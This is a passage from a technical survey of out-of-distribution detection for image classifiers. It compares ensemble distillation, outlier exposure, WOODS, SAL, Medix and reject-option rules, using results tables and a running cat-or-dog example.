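In Li and Hoiem's experiment, a single network had a negative log likelihood (NLL) of 0.423 on the unseen breeds. Plain distillation reduced it to 0.332, G-distillation to 0.307 and the full ensemble to 0.286. G-distillation kept about 85% of the ensemble's improvement with a tenth of the computation at run time, while plain distillation kept about two-thirds. The difference suggests that the unlabeled pictures helped.

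Li and Hoiem also compare the student with temperature scaling, which takes much less computation. The last three columns of the table are for unseen breeds. E99 is the error rate among answers given with at least 99% confidence. In a calibrated ensemble, each member has been temperature-scaled.

| Method | NLL, seen breeds | NLL, unseen breeds | Wrong labels | E99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.053 | 0.423 | 9.5% | 5.3% |
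| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.295 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Plain distillation | 0.060 | 0.332 | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| G-distillation | 0.062 | 0.307 | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| Ensemble | 0.033 | 0.286 | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 0.032 | 0.229 | 8.8% | 1.3% |

Temperature scaling, which needs neither an ensemble nor a pool of unlabeled images, cut the NLL on unseen breeds by 30%, compared with 27% for G-distillation and 46% for the calibrated ensemble. The starting NLL of 0.423 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 66% for the right label. Temperature scaling and G-distillation raise this to about 74%, and the calibrated ensemble to about 80%.

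On the breeds it was trained on, the G-distilled student had an 18% higher NLL than the ordinary network and mislabeled 2.1% of pictures, compared with the ordinary network's 1.6%. Plain distillation also did worse than the ordinary network on these breeds, so the unlabeled pictures cannot be the whole cause.

Combining the student with temperature scaling did not help either. On the cat-or-dog task, it raised the NLL on unseen breeds from 0.307 to 0.378. A student that learns from averaged probabilities is already less confident than an ordinary network, and fitting the temperature on familiar photographs sometimes gave a value below 1, which raises confidence. Li and Hoiem found that temperatures below 1 always made the classifier more overconfident, so for both kinds of student they used a fitted temperature only if it was at least 1.

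All these figures are for unfamiliar but applicable inputs, because Li and Hoiem set aside inapplicable pictures such as the pizza. They therefore tested the method, which Englesson and Azizpour cite for the car, on unseen breeds. Success on a borzoi would not show that the method lowers confidence on a car, because the student copies the ensemble's output for cars, which Li and Hoiem did not measure.

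### Faces, other tasks and the advice to developers

G-distillation did better on the task of labelling faces as male or female. Li and Hoiem trained networks on photographs of people aged 18 to 59 and tested them on younger and older people, with CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, as the pool. On the unfamiliar ages, G-distillation cut the NLL by 38%, compared with 33% for the calibrated ensemble and 26% for temperature scaling. The pool may explain part of the difference from the cat-or-dog task, because every picture in CelebA shows a face, while most pictures in ImageNet show neither a cat nor a dog.

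This result did not hold with a different network design. The main experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small network. When Li and Hoiem repeated the face task with the much deeper DenseNet-161, G-distillation had an NLL of 0.356 on the unfamiliar ages, about the same as temperature scaling at 0.355. The calibrated ensemble was best, at 0.300.

The other two tasks gave smaller differences. In one, networks sorted animals into mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians, and were tested on kinds of animal held back from training. G-distillation cut the NLL on those animals by 26%, compared with 23% for temperature scaling and 32% for the calibrated ensemble. In the other, networks identified the everyday objects in a photograph and were tested on a similar collection that other people had gathered later. No method improved the NLL on that collection by more than 5%.

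Li and Hoiem expected G-distillation to perform better than temperature scaling but worse than the ensemble. They concluded in 2020 that neither form of distillation consistently beats temperature scaling. They advise developers to calibrate their models or, better, to use calibrated ensembles.

They also tried to raise the temperature only for pictures that look unfamiliar. For this they used

T(x) = T0 + T1 × novelty(x)

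where novelty(x) is a score from an existing detector called ODIN, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With T0 = 1.5 and T1 = 2, for example, an ordinary pet would get a temperature of 1.5 and a very strange picture one of 3.5. The idea is appealing, but the fit on familiar photographs usually set T1 to zero, since those photographs give little reason to treat strange pictures differently. When Li and Hoiem "cheated" by fitting both numbers on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces, the method reached an NLL of 0.297, better than temperature scaling (0.328) and a calibrated ensemble (0.313) fitted on the same mixture. They therefore suggest collecting a small validation set from a different source. Unlike G-distillation, this needs pictures with labels, so it could help with new breeds but not directly with cars.

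### Students tested on house numbers

Englesson and Azizpour did test their own students on pictures that fit no class. They trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, then tested the students on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. (CIFAR-10 has a class for cars, so here house numbers replace the car as the example that fits no class.) House numbers are ordinary things to photograph, so they are a reasonable example of a natural OOD input.

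With plain distillation, the student's probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's on new CIFAR-10 photographs, but the student was clearly more confident than the ensemble on images of house numbers. This fits Li and Hoiem's argument that a student which learns only from the training photographs won't reliably copy the ensemble on other kinds of images.

Englesson and Azizpour's remedy uses altered copies of the training photographs instead of an unlabeled pool. Engineers commonly make such copies by cropping and mirroring, to enlarge a training set. In ordinary distillation, each copy keeps the ensemble's answer for the original photograph. Englesson and Azizpour ran the ensemble on each copy and used that answer as the target. If a crop leaves only a dog's ear and some grass, the ensemble may drop from 97% dog to 60%, and the student learns to be unsure about such a picture. They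 report a noticeable improvement on pictures of house numbers, and found that stronger alterations, which usually harm ordinary training, helped the student.

It is hard to judge how large the improvement was, because these results appear only as histograms of entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With ten labels, entropy runs from 0, when one label has all the probability, to about 2.30, when every label has 10%. The histograms show that the new student's answers to house numbers were more spread out than before. Without an AUROC or false-alarm rate, an engineer cannot tell how many house numbers a threshold would catch, or how many ordinary photographs it would flag by mistake.

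On CIFAR-100, a deeper student came closer to the ensemble's performance. The ensemble of 15 networks had an NLL of 0.743 on new photographs, a student with the same depth as one member had 0.819, and a student 50% deeper had 0.786. Distillation saves computation each time the classifier runs but requires more during training. The CIFAR students needed 2,500 passes through the data, compared with 85 for the ensemble's members.

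Englesson and Azizpour also tried to stop the student from copying the ensemble's mistakes. They mixed the ensemble's probabilities with the true label, giving the label just enough weight to bring the correct class level with the top wrong class or slightly ahead. If the ensemble gives a photograph of a dog 60% cat and 40% dog, the true label needs a weight of one sixth to bring "dog" level with "cat", since 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 = 0.5. The change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. It could not help with a picture of a car, which has no true label to mix in.

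### Ensembles on foreign pictures in later work

Ensembles are still a standard point of comparison. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses five ResNet-18 networks that differ only in their random seeds. It scores each picture by computing the variance of the members' probabilities for each label and adding up the results. The car that the members gave 0.98, 0.30 and 0.55 for "cat" would score about 0.16, and the car that every member gave 0.97 would score 0.

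Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how well ensembles and their students separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, using two scores. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Disagreement is total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the individual members. For the car with an average of 0.61, total uncertainty is 0.67 and the members' average entropy is 0.47, so disagreement is 0.20. If every member's probability were 0.61, total uncertainty would still be 0.67 but disagreement would be 0.

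Each ensemble had five members, and every figure is an average over 15 runs. Of the two network designs, VGG16 was trained from scratch and ResNet50 was pre-trained. An ordinary network and a plain student each give only one set of probabilities, so they have no disagreement score.

| Model | VGG16, total uncertainty | VGG16, disagreement | ResNet50, total uncertainty | ResNet50, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
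| Single network | 89.4% | none | 93.6% | none |
| Ensemble | 91.5% | 90.0% | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Plain student | 91.1% | none | 94.0% | none |
| Interval student | 92.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

*AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs, from Wang and colleagues. Chance is 50%.*

Averaging five networks improved the AUROC by only one or two percentage points over a single network. The plain student fell between the two, though the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The student's calibration was no better than a single network's. With VGG16, the expected calibration error on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs was 1.5 points for the ensemble, 6.4 for a single network and 6.9 for the plain student. The student learned only from the training photographs, so these results are weak evidence of what an unlabeled pool would have added.

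The disagreement scores are a problem for the argument behind ensembles. If members disagree mainly where training data is missing, disagreement should be a particularly good sign of a foreign picture. With ResNet50, its AUROC was 89.5%, below the 93.6% for a single network's entropy. Either the members agreed about many house numbers or they disagreed about many ordinary photographs, and we can't tell which from the AUROC alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a more general objection, that uncertainty about a label is not the same as a sign that the picture is foreign.

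The same experiments tested Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with random parts switched off. Its disagreement score had an AUROC of 51.4% on house numbers, hardly better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the runs were too similar to one another.

### Teaching the student how far the members disagree

A plain student that outputs 61% cat for the car has lost information about how much the ensemble's members disagreed. Its output is the same whether they ranged from 30% to 98% or all gave 61%. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, call copying the average into one network a "naive approach" that does not perform well. Applied work still uses some form of it. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation* (2025) trains one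 network to approximate an ensemble that marks blood vessels in images of the eye.

The interval student in the table keeps part of the lost information. For each label, Wang and colleagues record the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives. For the car, these are 0.30 and 0.98 for "cat", and 0.02 and 0.70 for "dog". They then take one probability from each interval, at the same relative position in each, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the car, that position is the midpoint, which gives 0.64 for "cat" and 0.36 for "dog". The student learns these probabilities, the widths of the intervals (0.68 for both labels) and the relative position (0.5), so a two-label student has five outputs. Its disagreement score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the intervals allow, about 0.6 for this car.

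The interval student had the best AUROC with both network designs, at 93.6% and 96.7%, and took about a fifth of the ensemble's running time. It also outperformed the ensemble it learned from. Copying can hardly explain that, so some of the gain may come from the different score or from how the student generalises beyond its training pictures. Larger ensembles performed steadily better but did not clearly produce better students. The method's limits include a calibration error of 6.7 points on ordinary photographs with VGG16, and Wang and colleagues expect difficulties with 100 or 1,000 labels, where most probabilities are close to zero. Also, if every member gives the car a probability of 0.97, the interval has no width and the student learns to be confident.

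Park and colleagues teach the student a distribution of networks. In a simplified version for the cat-or-dog task, the student would output two numbers for each picture: the average gap between the cat and dog scores, and how much that gap varies between ensemble members. If the average gap is 0.5 and the spread is 2, the student can generate new "members" by drawing Z from a standard bell curve and computing 0.5 + 2Z. A draw of 1 gives a gap of 2.5, or 92% cat, and a draw of −1 gives a gap of −1.5, or 18% cat. They report that this method outperforms earlier ways of distilling ensembles, including on problems where the data changes after training.

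Their analysis also helps with choosing the pool of pictures used for distillation. If the functions involved change smoothly, the student's error on any new picture is at most its error on the nearest picture in the pool, plus a constant times the distance between the two. Park and colleagues conclude that the pool should resemble the test data, and suggest held-out data from the same distribution as the training set. For a cat-or-dog classifier, that would mean more pictures of cats and dogs. A car may be far from all of them, and the guarantee then becomes too weak to be useful. An engineer who expects cars would do better to include some in the pool, although this can guarantee at most that the student gives the same answers as the ensemble.

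## Second view: train the model to give an even answer on images outside its classes

A student network copies the ensemble's answer to the car, even if every member makes the same confident mistake. Outlier exposure avoids this by setting the target answer in advance. The engineer collects pictures that fit none of the labels and trains the classifier to give every label the same probability for each one. For the cat-or-dog classifier, the target for a car is 50% cat and 50% dog.

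### The added term in the loss

Hendrycks and colleagues take a classifier that has finished its ordinary training and usually train it for ten more passes with a second term in the loss. For a labelled photograph x with the correct label y, and an outside picture x′, the loss is

−ln p(y | x) + λ × H(x′)

The first term is the usual training loss. H is the cross-entropy between an even distribution and the classifier's output on the outside picture. With two labels,

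H(x′) = −0.5 × ln p(cat | x′) − 0.5 × ln p(dog | x′)

If the classifier assigns a picture of a car a 98% probability of being a cat, H is 1.97. At 61%, H is 0.72, and at 50% it reaches its minimum of 0.69. Nearly all of the possible reduction in the loss therefore comes from lowering the probability from 98% to 61%.

The number λ sets the weight given to the outside pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text, which barely affected accuracy on the known classes. They chose λ using artificial outliers they made, such as photographs cut into 16 shuffled tiles, so that the datasets in the final test were new to the classifier.

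### Even odds or the ensemble's average

For some cars, distillation and exposure have similar targets. The three networks in the earlier example gave a car an average of 0.61 for "cat", which is not far from exposure's target of 0.5.

The two methods' targets differ widely when the members agree on a confident answer. If every member gives a car 0.97 for "cat", distillation teaches the student that mistake, while exposure teaches 0.5. But if they give 0.97 to a picture that really shows a cat, distillation preserves the correct answer, and exposure trains the classifier to be less confident in it. Distillation relies on separately trained networks disagreeing about pictures that fit no label, whereas exposure relies on the engineer knowing that no label fits any picture in the outside collection.

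Exposure also requires choosing a target output that represents "no information". Suppose 90% of the labelled photographs show dogs. Someone guessing the label without seeing the picture should say 90% dog, so a 90–10 split might seem a more natural target than even odds. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this option for unbalanced classes, but found that the even target worked well enough on their data. The even target also suits a system that relies on plain confidence, because low confidence then serves as the warning. A classifier that had perfectly learned the 90–10 target would report 90% confidence on every car, so the engineer would need a different score, such as the distance between the output and the 90–10 split.

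### The original experiments

For classifiers of small photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outside pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of 32-by-32-pixel images from the web. They often used only about 1% of it, and a sample of 50,000 pictures worked almost as well. For classifiers of larger photographs, they used ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

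On CIFAR-10, exposure reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 34.9% to 9.5%, or from 349 to 95 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%.

These averages include test sets of random noise and computer-generated blobs, which are not natural OOD inputs. The last two columns of the table average only the test sets made of photographs.

| Training data | All test sets, before | All test sets, after | Photographs only, before | Photographs only, after |
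|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 65.3% | 3.5% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 69.4% | 50.7% |

*False-alarm rates at 95% detection, before and after outlier exposure, from the results of Hendrycks and colleagues.*

Exposure still helps on photographs, but on CIFAR-100 and Places365 the detector raises a false alarm on about half of the pictures that do fit a known class. The improvement also depends on how closely the OOD inputs resemble the known classes. A classifier of 365 kinds of scene did not improve on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, where its false-alarm rate was 87.3% before exposure and 87.5% after.

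Ten extra training passes with this method raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Using the outside pictures from the start of training took longer but gave better results, with an error rate of 4.26% and a false-alarm rate of 6.15%.

### Why noise does not work as a substitute

Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outside pictures, instead of collecting them, by distorting images with noise. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better than before at detecting new OOD inputs. A network can satisfy the second term by learning to answer 50% whenever a picture is grainy, which leaves its answer to a sharp photograph of a car unchanged.

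They also tested images that a generative adversarial network (GAN) produced near the boundaries between the classifier's classes. A GAN is a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. On CIFAR-10 the false-alarm rate rose from 32.3% to 37.3%, and further training with real outside pictures lowered it to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100 it went from 66.6% to 66.2%, then to 49.0% after the further training.

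The reverse substitution worked much better, as exposure to ordinary web pictures cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's false-alarm rate on random noise from 14.4% to 0.7%. These results fit Englesson and Azizpour's suggestion that large unlabeled datasets are the right source of natural OOD inputs. The collection must also be varied, because a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outside pictures came only from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

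### Calibration when half the pictures are foreign

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested calibration on equal numbers of ordinary and OOD pictures, counting every answer to an OOD picture as wrong. They fitted a temperature to each classifier on ordinary held-out pictures, then computed the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in expected calibration error.

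Exposure roughly halved the error on CIFAR-10, from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points, and lowered it from 14.7 to 8.2 points on CIFAR-100.

Even a perfect result would leave some error on this test, because the highest softmax probability cannot be zero. A ten-label classifier that was perfect on pictures from its classes and gave every label exactly 10% on all other pictures would have an RMS error of √((0² + 10²)/2), or about 7 points. For the cat-or-dog classifier, the gap is 50 points instead of 10, so the RMS error would be about 35 points.

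Hendrycks and colleagues suggest stretching the confidence scale so that the lowest possible value becomes zero. For K labels, the new confidence is

(p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With two labels this is 2p − 1, so 50% becomes 0% and 99.3% becomes 98.6%. After exposure, rescaling reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 9.3 to 6.7 points. Rescaling works for the car, but it can make the confidence on difficult pets wrong. If the classifier gives some blurred animals 60% confidence and labels 60% of them correctly, rescaling lowers that confidence to 20%.

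### Cats and dogs in the unlabeled pool

The even target is wrong for a picture that shows a cat. Before training, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture in 80 Million Tiny Images that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, but this may leave other photographs of the same kinds of animal. To get a collection with no cats or dogs, an engineer would have to check it by hand or trust an automatic filter.

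In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) propose collecting the pictures that a classifier receives once it is in use. These pictures take almost no effort to gather and often match future inputs better than a collection made elsewhere. However, using them makes this problem much worse, because people will presumably send a cat-or-dog classifier mostly pictures of cats and dogs.

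They describe the pool as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π) × P_in + π × P_out

P_in is the distribution of ordinary inputs, P_out is the distribution of outside pictures, and π is the share of outside pictures in the pool. "Wild" means only that nobody has sorted the pictures, so the engineer sees the mixture but does not know which distribution each picture came from.

Some invented counts show what happens if the engineer applies outlier exposure to the whole pool. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cats and 1,000 labelled dogs, and that the pool contains 900 cats, 900 dogs and 200 other pictures, so π is 0.1. The labelled cats have a target of 100% cat. The 900 cats in the pool have a target of 50%, and with λ at 0.5 each counts half as much as a labelled one, which makes them worth 450. If the network cannot tell the two groups of cats apart, the loss is lowest when it gives them all the weighted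 average of the targets:

(1,000 × 1 + 450 × 0.5) / (1,000 + 450) = 0.845

The classifier learns to be only 84.5% sure of a clear cat. In the invented web pool from the discussion of density, 2% of the pictures showed cats. At that rate, the 2,000 pool pictures would include 40 cats, and the same calculation gives 99.0%. A few cats in a general web collection do little harm, so the problem mainly affects pools that come from the classifier's own users.

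In this idealised calculation, cars would still get 50%, so a threshold between 50% and 84.5% could separate them from clear cats. Real training does worse than this calculation suggests. Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers on pools with different values of π, using random web pictures both as the outside part of the pool and as the OOD test set. Their false-positive rate counts accepted OOD pictures, which is the opposite of the convention Hendrycks and colleagues use. The table compares plain exposure with their method, WOODS.

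| Share of outside pictures in the pool (π) | Outlier exposure | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 65.4% | 49.9% |
| 10% | 72.2% | 55.5% |
| 5% | 75.3% | 62.5% |

*OOD pictures accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, from Katz-Samuels and colleagues. Lower is better.*

With a clean pool, exposure is about as good as WOODS. Both get worse as ordinary pictures fill the pool, but exposure deteriorates sooner.

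### WOODS: reject as much of the pool as the labelled pictures allow

WOODS ("wild OOD detection sans supervision") trains a detector alongside the classifier. Ideally, the detector would reject as many outside pictures as possible within two limits. It may reject at most a small share α of the labelled photographs, and the classifier must stay about as accurate as before. No clean set of outside pictures exists, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues instead train the detector to reject as much of the whole pool as the limits allow.

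The replacement works because a detector that has rejected as many pets as the limit allows can raise its total only by rejecting other pictures. In a pool of 900 pets and 100 other pictures, with α at 5%, the detector can reject only about 45 of the pets if they resemble the labelled ones. The largest possible total is therefore about 145, which includes all 100 other pictures. The engineer doesn't need to know π or which pictures are foreign.

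This reasoning assumes the pets in the pool have the same distribution as the labelled pets. If the labelled photographs are studio portraits and users send dim phone pictures, the detector could reject many of the phone pictures without breaking the limit. Unseen breeds cause the same problem, because the mixture has only two parts. If P_in contains no borzois, a borzoi counts as an outside picture.

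WOODS also gives up the even answer. Its detector uses the classifier's energy, which for two labels is

E = −ln(e^(cat score) + e^(dog score))

Training pushes the energy below zero for labelled photographs and above zero for as much of the pool as possible. Scores of 4 and −1 give an energy of −4.0, while scores of −50 and −55 give 50.0. Softmax gives 99.3% cat for both pairs, but energy also depends on how high the scores are, so it can mark a car as foreign even when softmax gives one class a high percentage. The system must therefore check the energy before showing the percentages to a user.

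In practice, the loss includes a penalty for each limit the network exceeds. After each pass through the data, the program increases the penalty weight for any limit the network still exceeds by more than a small tolerance. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 5% and allowed the classification loss to reach twice its original value.

They prove for the two-label case that, under mild conditions, the trained detector's loss on outside pictures approaches the best achievable value as the labelled set and the pool grow. The error term is proportional to 1/π, so halving π, the share of outside pictures, doubles the error term. The proof also requires a limit on how flexible the network is. Deep networks can fit even random labels, which would make the bound useless, and they argue but do not prove that their training procedure restrains the network enough.

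In the main experiment, π was 0.1 and CIFAR-100 supplied the ordinary pictures. The OOD test pictures came from the same source as the outside part of the pool. Averaged over five sources, the classifier accepted 79.9% of OOD pictures using its plain confidence, 18.9% with outlier exposure and 11.5% with WOODS. A variant of WOODS with a small separate network as its detector accepted 7.8%. WOODS also kept more of the classifier's accuracy, 74.8% compared with 71.7% for outlier exposure. However, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used some known outside pictures to choose their settings, so the method still relied on some sorted data.

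### SAL: use gradients to find the outside pictures

WOODS never decides which pool pictures are foreign. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, try to pick them out first. Their method, SAL ("separate and learn"), relies on gradients. A picture's gradient is a list with one number per weight, and each number gives how fast the loss on that picture would change if that weight changed slightly. The method works as follows:

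1. Train a classifier on the labelled photographs and average their gradients. This average is the reference.
2. Compute a gradient for each pool picture, treating the classifier's own answer as the correct label, and subtract the reference.
3. Find the single direction along which these differences are largest overall (the top singular vector).
4. Score each pool picture by the square of its difference along that direction.
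5. Set a threshold that about 95% of the labelled photographs fall below, and treat every pool picture above it as a candidate outlier.
6. Train a detector to separate the labelled photographs from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier on its labels.

Suppose, for example, that a gradient had only two numbers and the main direction were (0.6, 0.8). If a cat image's difference is (0.2, −0.1), its component along that direction is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, and squaring this gives a score of 0.0016. If a car image's difference is (3, 4), its component is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and its score is 25.

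The filter could miss the cars that matter most, those the classifier confidently calls cats. The loss treats the classifier's answer as correct, so the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the confidence. This factor is 0.39 for a car classified as a cat with 61% confidence and 0.007 for one at 99.3%. Unless the network's scores are unusually sensitive to its weights for the second car, its gradient will be small, like that of an ordinary cat image.

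Du and colleagues prove bounds on both kinds of filtering error. With enough data, the share of ordinary pictures that the filter wrongly removes falls to a small value proportional to the lowest loss that the network design can reach on the labelled task. The share of outside pictures that it misses can approach zero if the pool's gradients differ enough from those of the labelled pictures. They also prove that the final detector then comes close to the best possible one. The condition on gradients might fail for the confidently misclassified car. The theorems also require the number of pictures to grow in proportion to the number of weights, and modern networks often have far more weights than training pictures. The theorems explain why the filter can work, but an engineer can't use them to predict the error for a particular pool.

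When the outside pictures were photographs of textures, the filter wrongly removed 1.8% of the ordinary pictures on CIFAR-10 and missed 17% of the textures. On CIFAR-100 it wrongly removed 3.7% and missed 30%. At the CIFAR-100 rates, a pool of 900 ordinary and 100 outside pictures would yield about 33 ordinary and 70 outside candidates, so nearly a third of the "outliers" would be ordinary pictures.

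The final detector performed very well despite this noise. In the same CIFAR-100 test as WOODS, with π at 0.1, SAL accepted 1.9% of OOD pictures on average, compared with 7.8% for the better version of WOODS. Most of the difference came from photographs of places, of which SAL accepted 3.5% and WOODS 29.6%. SAL's classifier was slightly less accurate, at 73.7% compared with 75.2%. SAL's performance also depended heavily on the filtering score. When Du and colleagues replaced theirs with an earlier one based on the overall size of a gradient, the average share of OOD pictures accepted rose to 23.8%.

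### Medix: compare medians

A few extreme values can move an average a long way but usually have little effect on a median. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to build another filter. It computes the same reference gradient as SAL from the labelled photographs, but summarises the pool's gradients by taking the median of each component separately. In its experiments, this median moved steadily away from the reference as outside pictures entered the pool. The filter therefore removes the pictures whose absence brings the median closest to the reference.

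Suppose each picture's gradient is a single number, the reference is 0.1, and the pool contains three pets at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and two cars at 5 and 6. The average is 2.26, but the median is 0.2, which is 0.1 from the reference. Removing one car lowers the median to 0.15, and removing both lowers it to 0.1. Removing the pet at 0 instead would raise it to 2.6. The program tests how leaving out each picture changes the median, removes a large batch of the pictures whose absence brings it closest to the reference, and repeats until further removals make almost no difference. It then trains a detector on the removed pictures the same way SAL does.

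The median is useful only while ordinary pictures form the majority, so the analysis covers pools in which π is at most one half. It also assumes that gradients within each group rarely stray far from their centre and that the two centres lie well apart. With a very large pool and well-separated groups, the bounds on the two filtering errors come down to

- ordinary pictures wrongly removed: at most π / (1 − π)
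- outside pictures missed: at most (1 − π) / 2π

With π at 0.1, the second bound is 450%, which rules out nothing. Both bounds are below 100% only if π lies between one third and one half. At 0.4, they allow the filter to remove up to 67% of the ordinary pictures and miss up to 75% of the outside ones. The first bound doesn't depend on the use of medians. The analysis considers a filter that keeps exactly as many pictures as the pool has ordinary ones, so each outside picture it keeps displaces one ordinary picture. A filter that kept the same number at random would also satisfy the bound. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover an ideal filter, which the step-by-step program they run only approximates.

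The case for Medix therefore rests on its experiments. When half of each pool was outside pictures, Medix accepted 0.8% of OOD pictures on CIFAR-10, against 3.4% for WOODS and 6.2% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 5.4%, 6.7% and 14.3%. WOODS did better in a test with ImageNet as the ordinary data and textures as the OOD pictures, accepting 5.4% to Medix's 7.5%. The main comparison leaves out SAL, and the Medix and SAL papers use different values of π, so their results do not show which filter is better.

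Abbas and colleagues also replaced their filter with a simple rule that treats low-confidence pool pictures as outliers. With house numbers as the outside pictures and CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the resulting detector accepted 35.4% of house numbers, compared with 0.2% for Medix. In another test, they discarded every pool picture with confidence below 60% before filtering, and the results hardly changed. This is some evidence that a gradient filter can also find outside pictures on which the classifier is fairly confident, although Medix, like SAL, treats the classifier's answer as the correct label.

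The filter is slow for the amount of data it handles. It took between 75 and 91 minutes to process about 15,000 pool pictures on an A100, a powerful GPU. That is manageable for an occasional update, but a popular application could collect that many pictures very quickly.

### How realistic the test pools are

Katz-Samuels, Du, Abbas and their colleagues all simulated the pool by mixing standard datasets in a chosen proportion, rather than using one from a real application. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS to a more practical task, classifying plant diseases, and describes WOODS's use of unlabeled data of unknown origin as the most realistic assumption among the methods it compares. Its pool was also artificial, mixing roughly equal numbers of held-out plant pictures and pictures of other objects from ImageNet-O.

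In the main tests of WOODS, SAL and Medix, too, the pool contained the same type of OOD picture as the test. For example, a detector tested on house numbers had trained on a pool that included them. These tests resemble a cat-or-dog service whose users keep sending cars, if the engineer retrains the detector on last month's pictures. They are a poor guide to how the detector would handle the first car the service receives. WOODS did much worse on house numbers when its pool contained random web pictures instead.

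## Third view: refuse the input or answer "neither"

After outlier exposure, a classifier gives 50% cat and 50% dog both for a car and for a blurred animal that could be either, so a user can't tell the two cases apart. The user needs to, because a closer photograph may settle whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but no photograph of a car will make either label right. On the third view, the system should report the two cases differently and be able to decline to answer.

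*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) gives an example with three output probabilities, one for each of two classes and one for neither. If the classes are cat and dog, (0.9, 0.1, 0) means the picture shows a fairly clear cat, (0.4, 0.6, 0) means the animal is hard to identify, and (0.1, 0, 0.9) means the picture probably shows something else.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chi-Keung Chow published the basic rule for declining to answer. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it, the system should refuse when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for refusing. If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a right one carries none, the expected penalty for answering is one minus the probability of the chosen label. With a refusal penalty of 0.2, the system answers when its confidence is at least 80% and refuses otherwise.

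A penalty of 0.2 for refusing means that five refusals are as bad as one mistake. With two labels, the penalty must be below 0.5 for the classifier ever to refuse, because its confidence in the more likely label is never below 50%.

Chow's rule works well for blurred animals if the classifier is calibrated. It does not help with a car that the classifier classifies as a cat with 99% confidence, because the rule assumes that one of the labels is right.

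### Adding outliers to the rule

The rule needs a second probability. Let ρ be the probability that the picture is an outlier, meaning here that neither label fits it, and let p be the probability of the chosen label if the picture does show a cat or a dog. The expected cost of answering is then

(1 − ρ) × (1 − p) + ρ × (cost of labelling an outlier)

Suppose ρ is 0.4, p is 0.99, the loss is 1 for mislabelling an inlier or labelling an outlier, and the loss for refusing is 0.2. The expected loss from answering is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.406, about twice the loss from refusing, so the system should refuse. If it considered only label confidence, it would estimate the loss from answering as just 0.01.

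With a label confidence of 99%, refusing becomes the better choice once ρ passes about 19%. With a confidence of 85%, the threshold falls to about 6%, because doubt about the label already brings the chance of error close to the point where refusing is better. The choice also depends on the penalties. If the classifier is a toy and the penalty for calling a car a cat is only 0.3, the expected penalty for answering in the first example is 0.126, and the system should answer.

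A stricter confidence threshold does not reliably do the same job. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that such a threshold can give arbitrarily bad decisions. Their opening example is a classifier of cats and dogs that receives pictures of aeroplanes. Suppose a picture has a 0.99% chance of showing a cat, a 0.01% chance of showing a dog and a 99% chance of showing neither. A perfect two-label classifier divides the first two numbers by their sum, 1%, and reports 99% cat. For a picture that is equally likely to show either animal, it reports 50% whether the chance of "neither" is 1% or 99%. No threshold on the reported confidence can separate these last two cases, because the division removes the chance of "neither".

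### A threshold on a score, or an extra label

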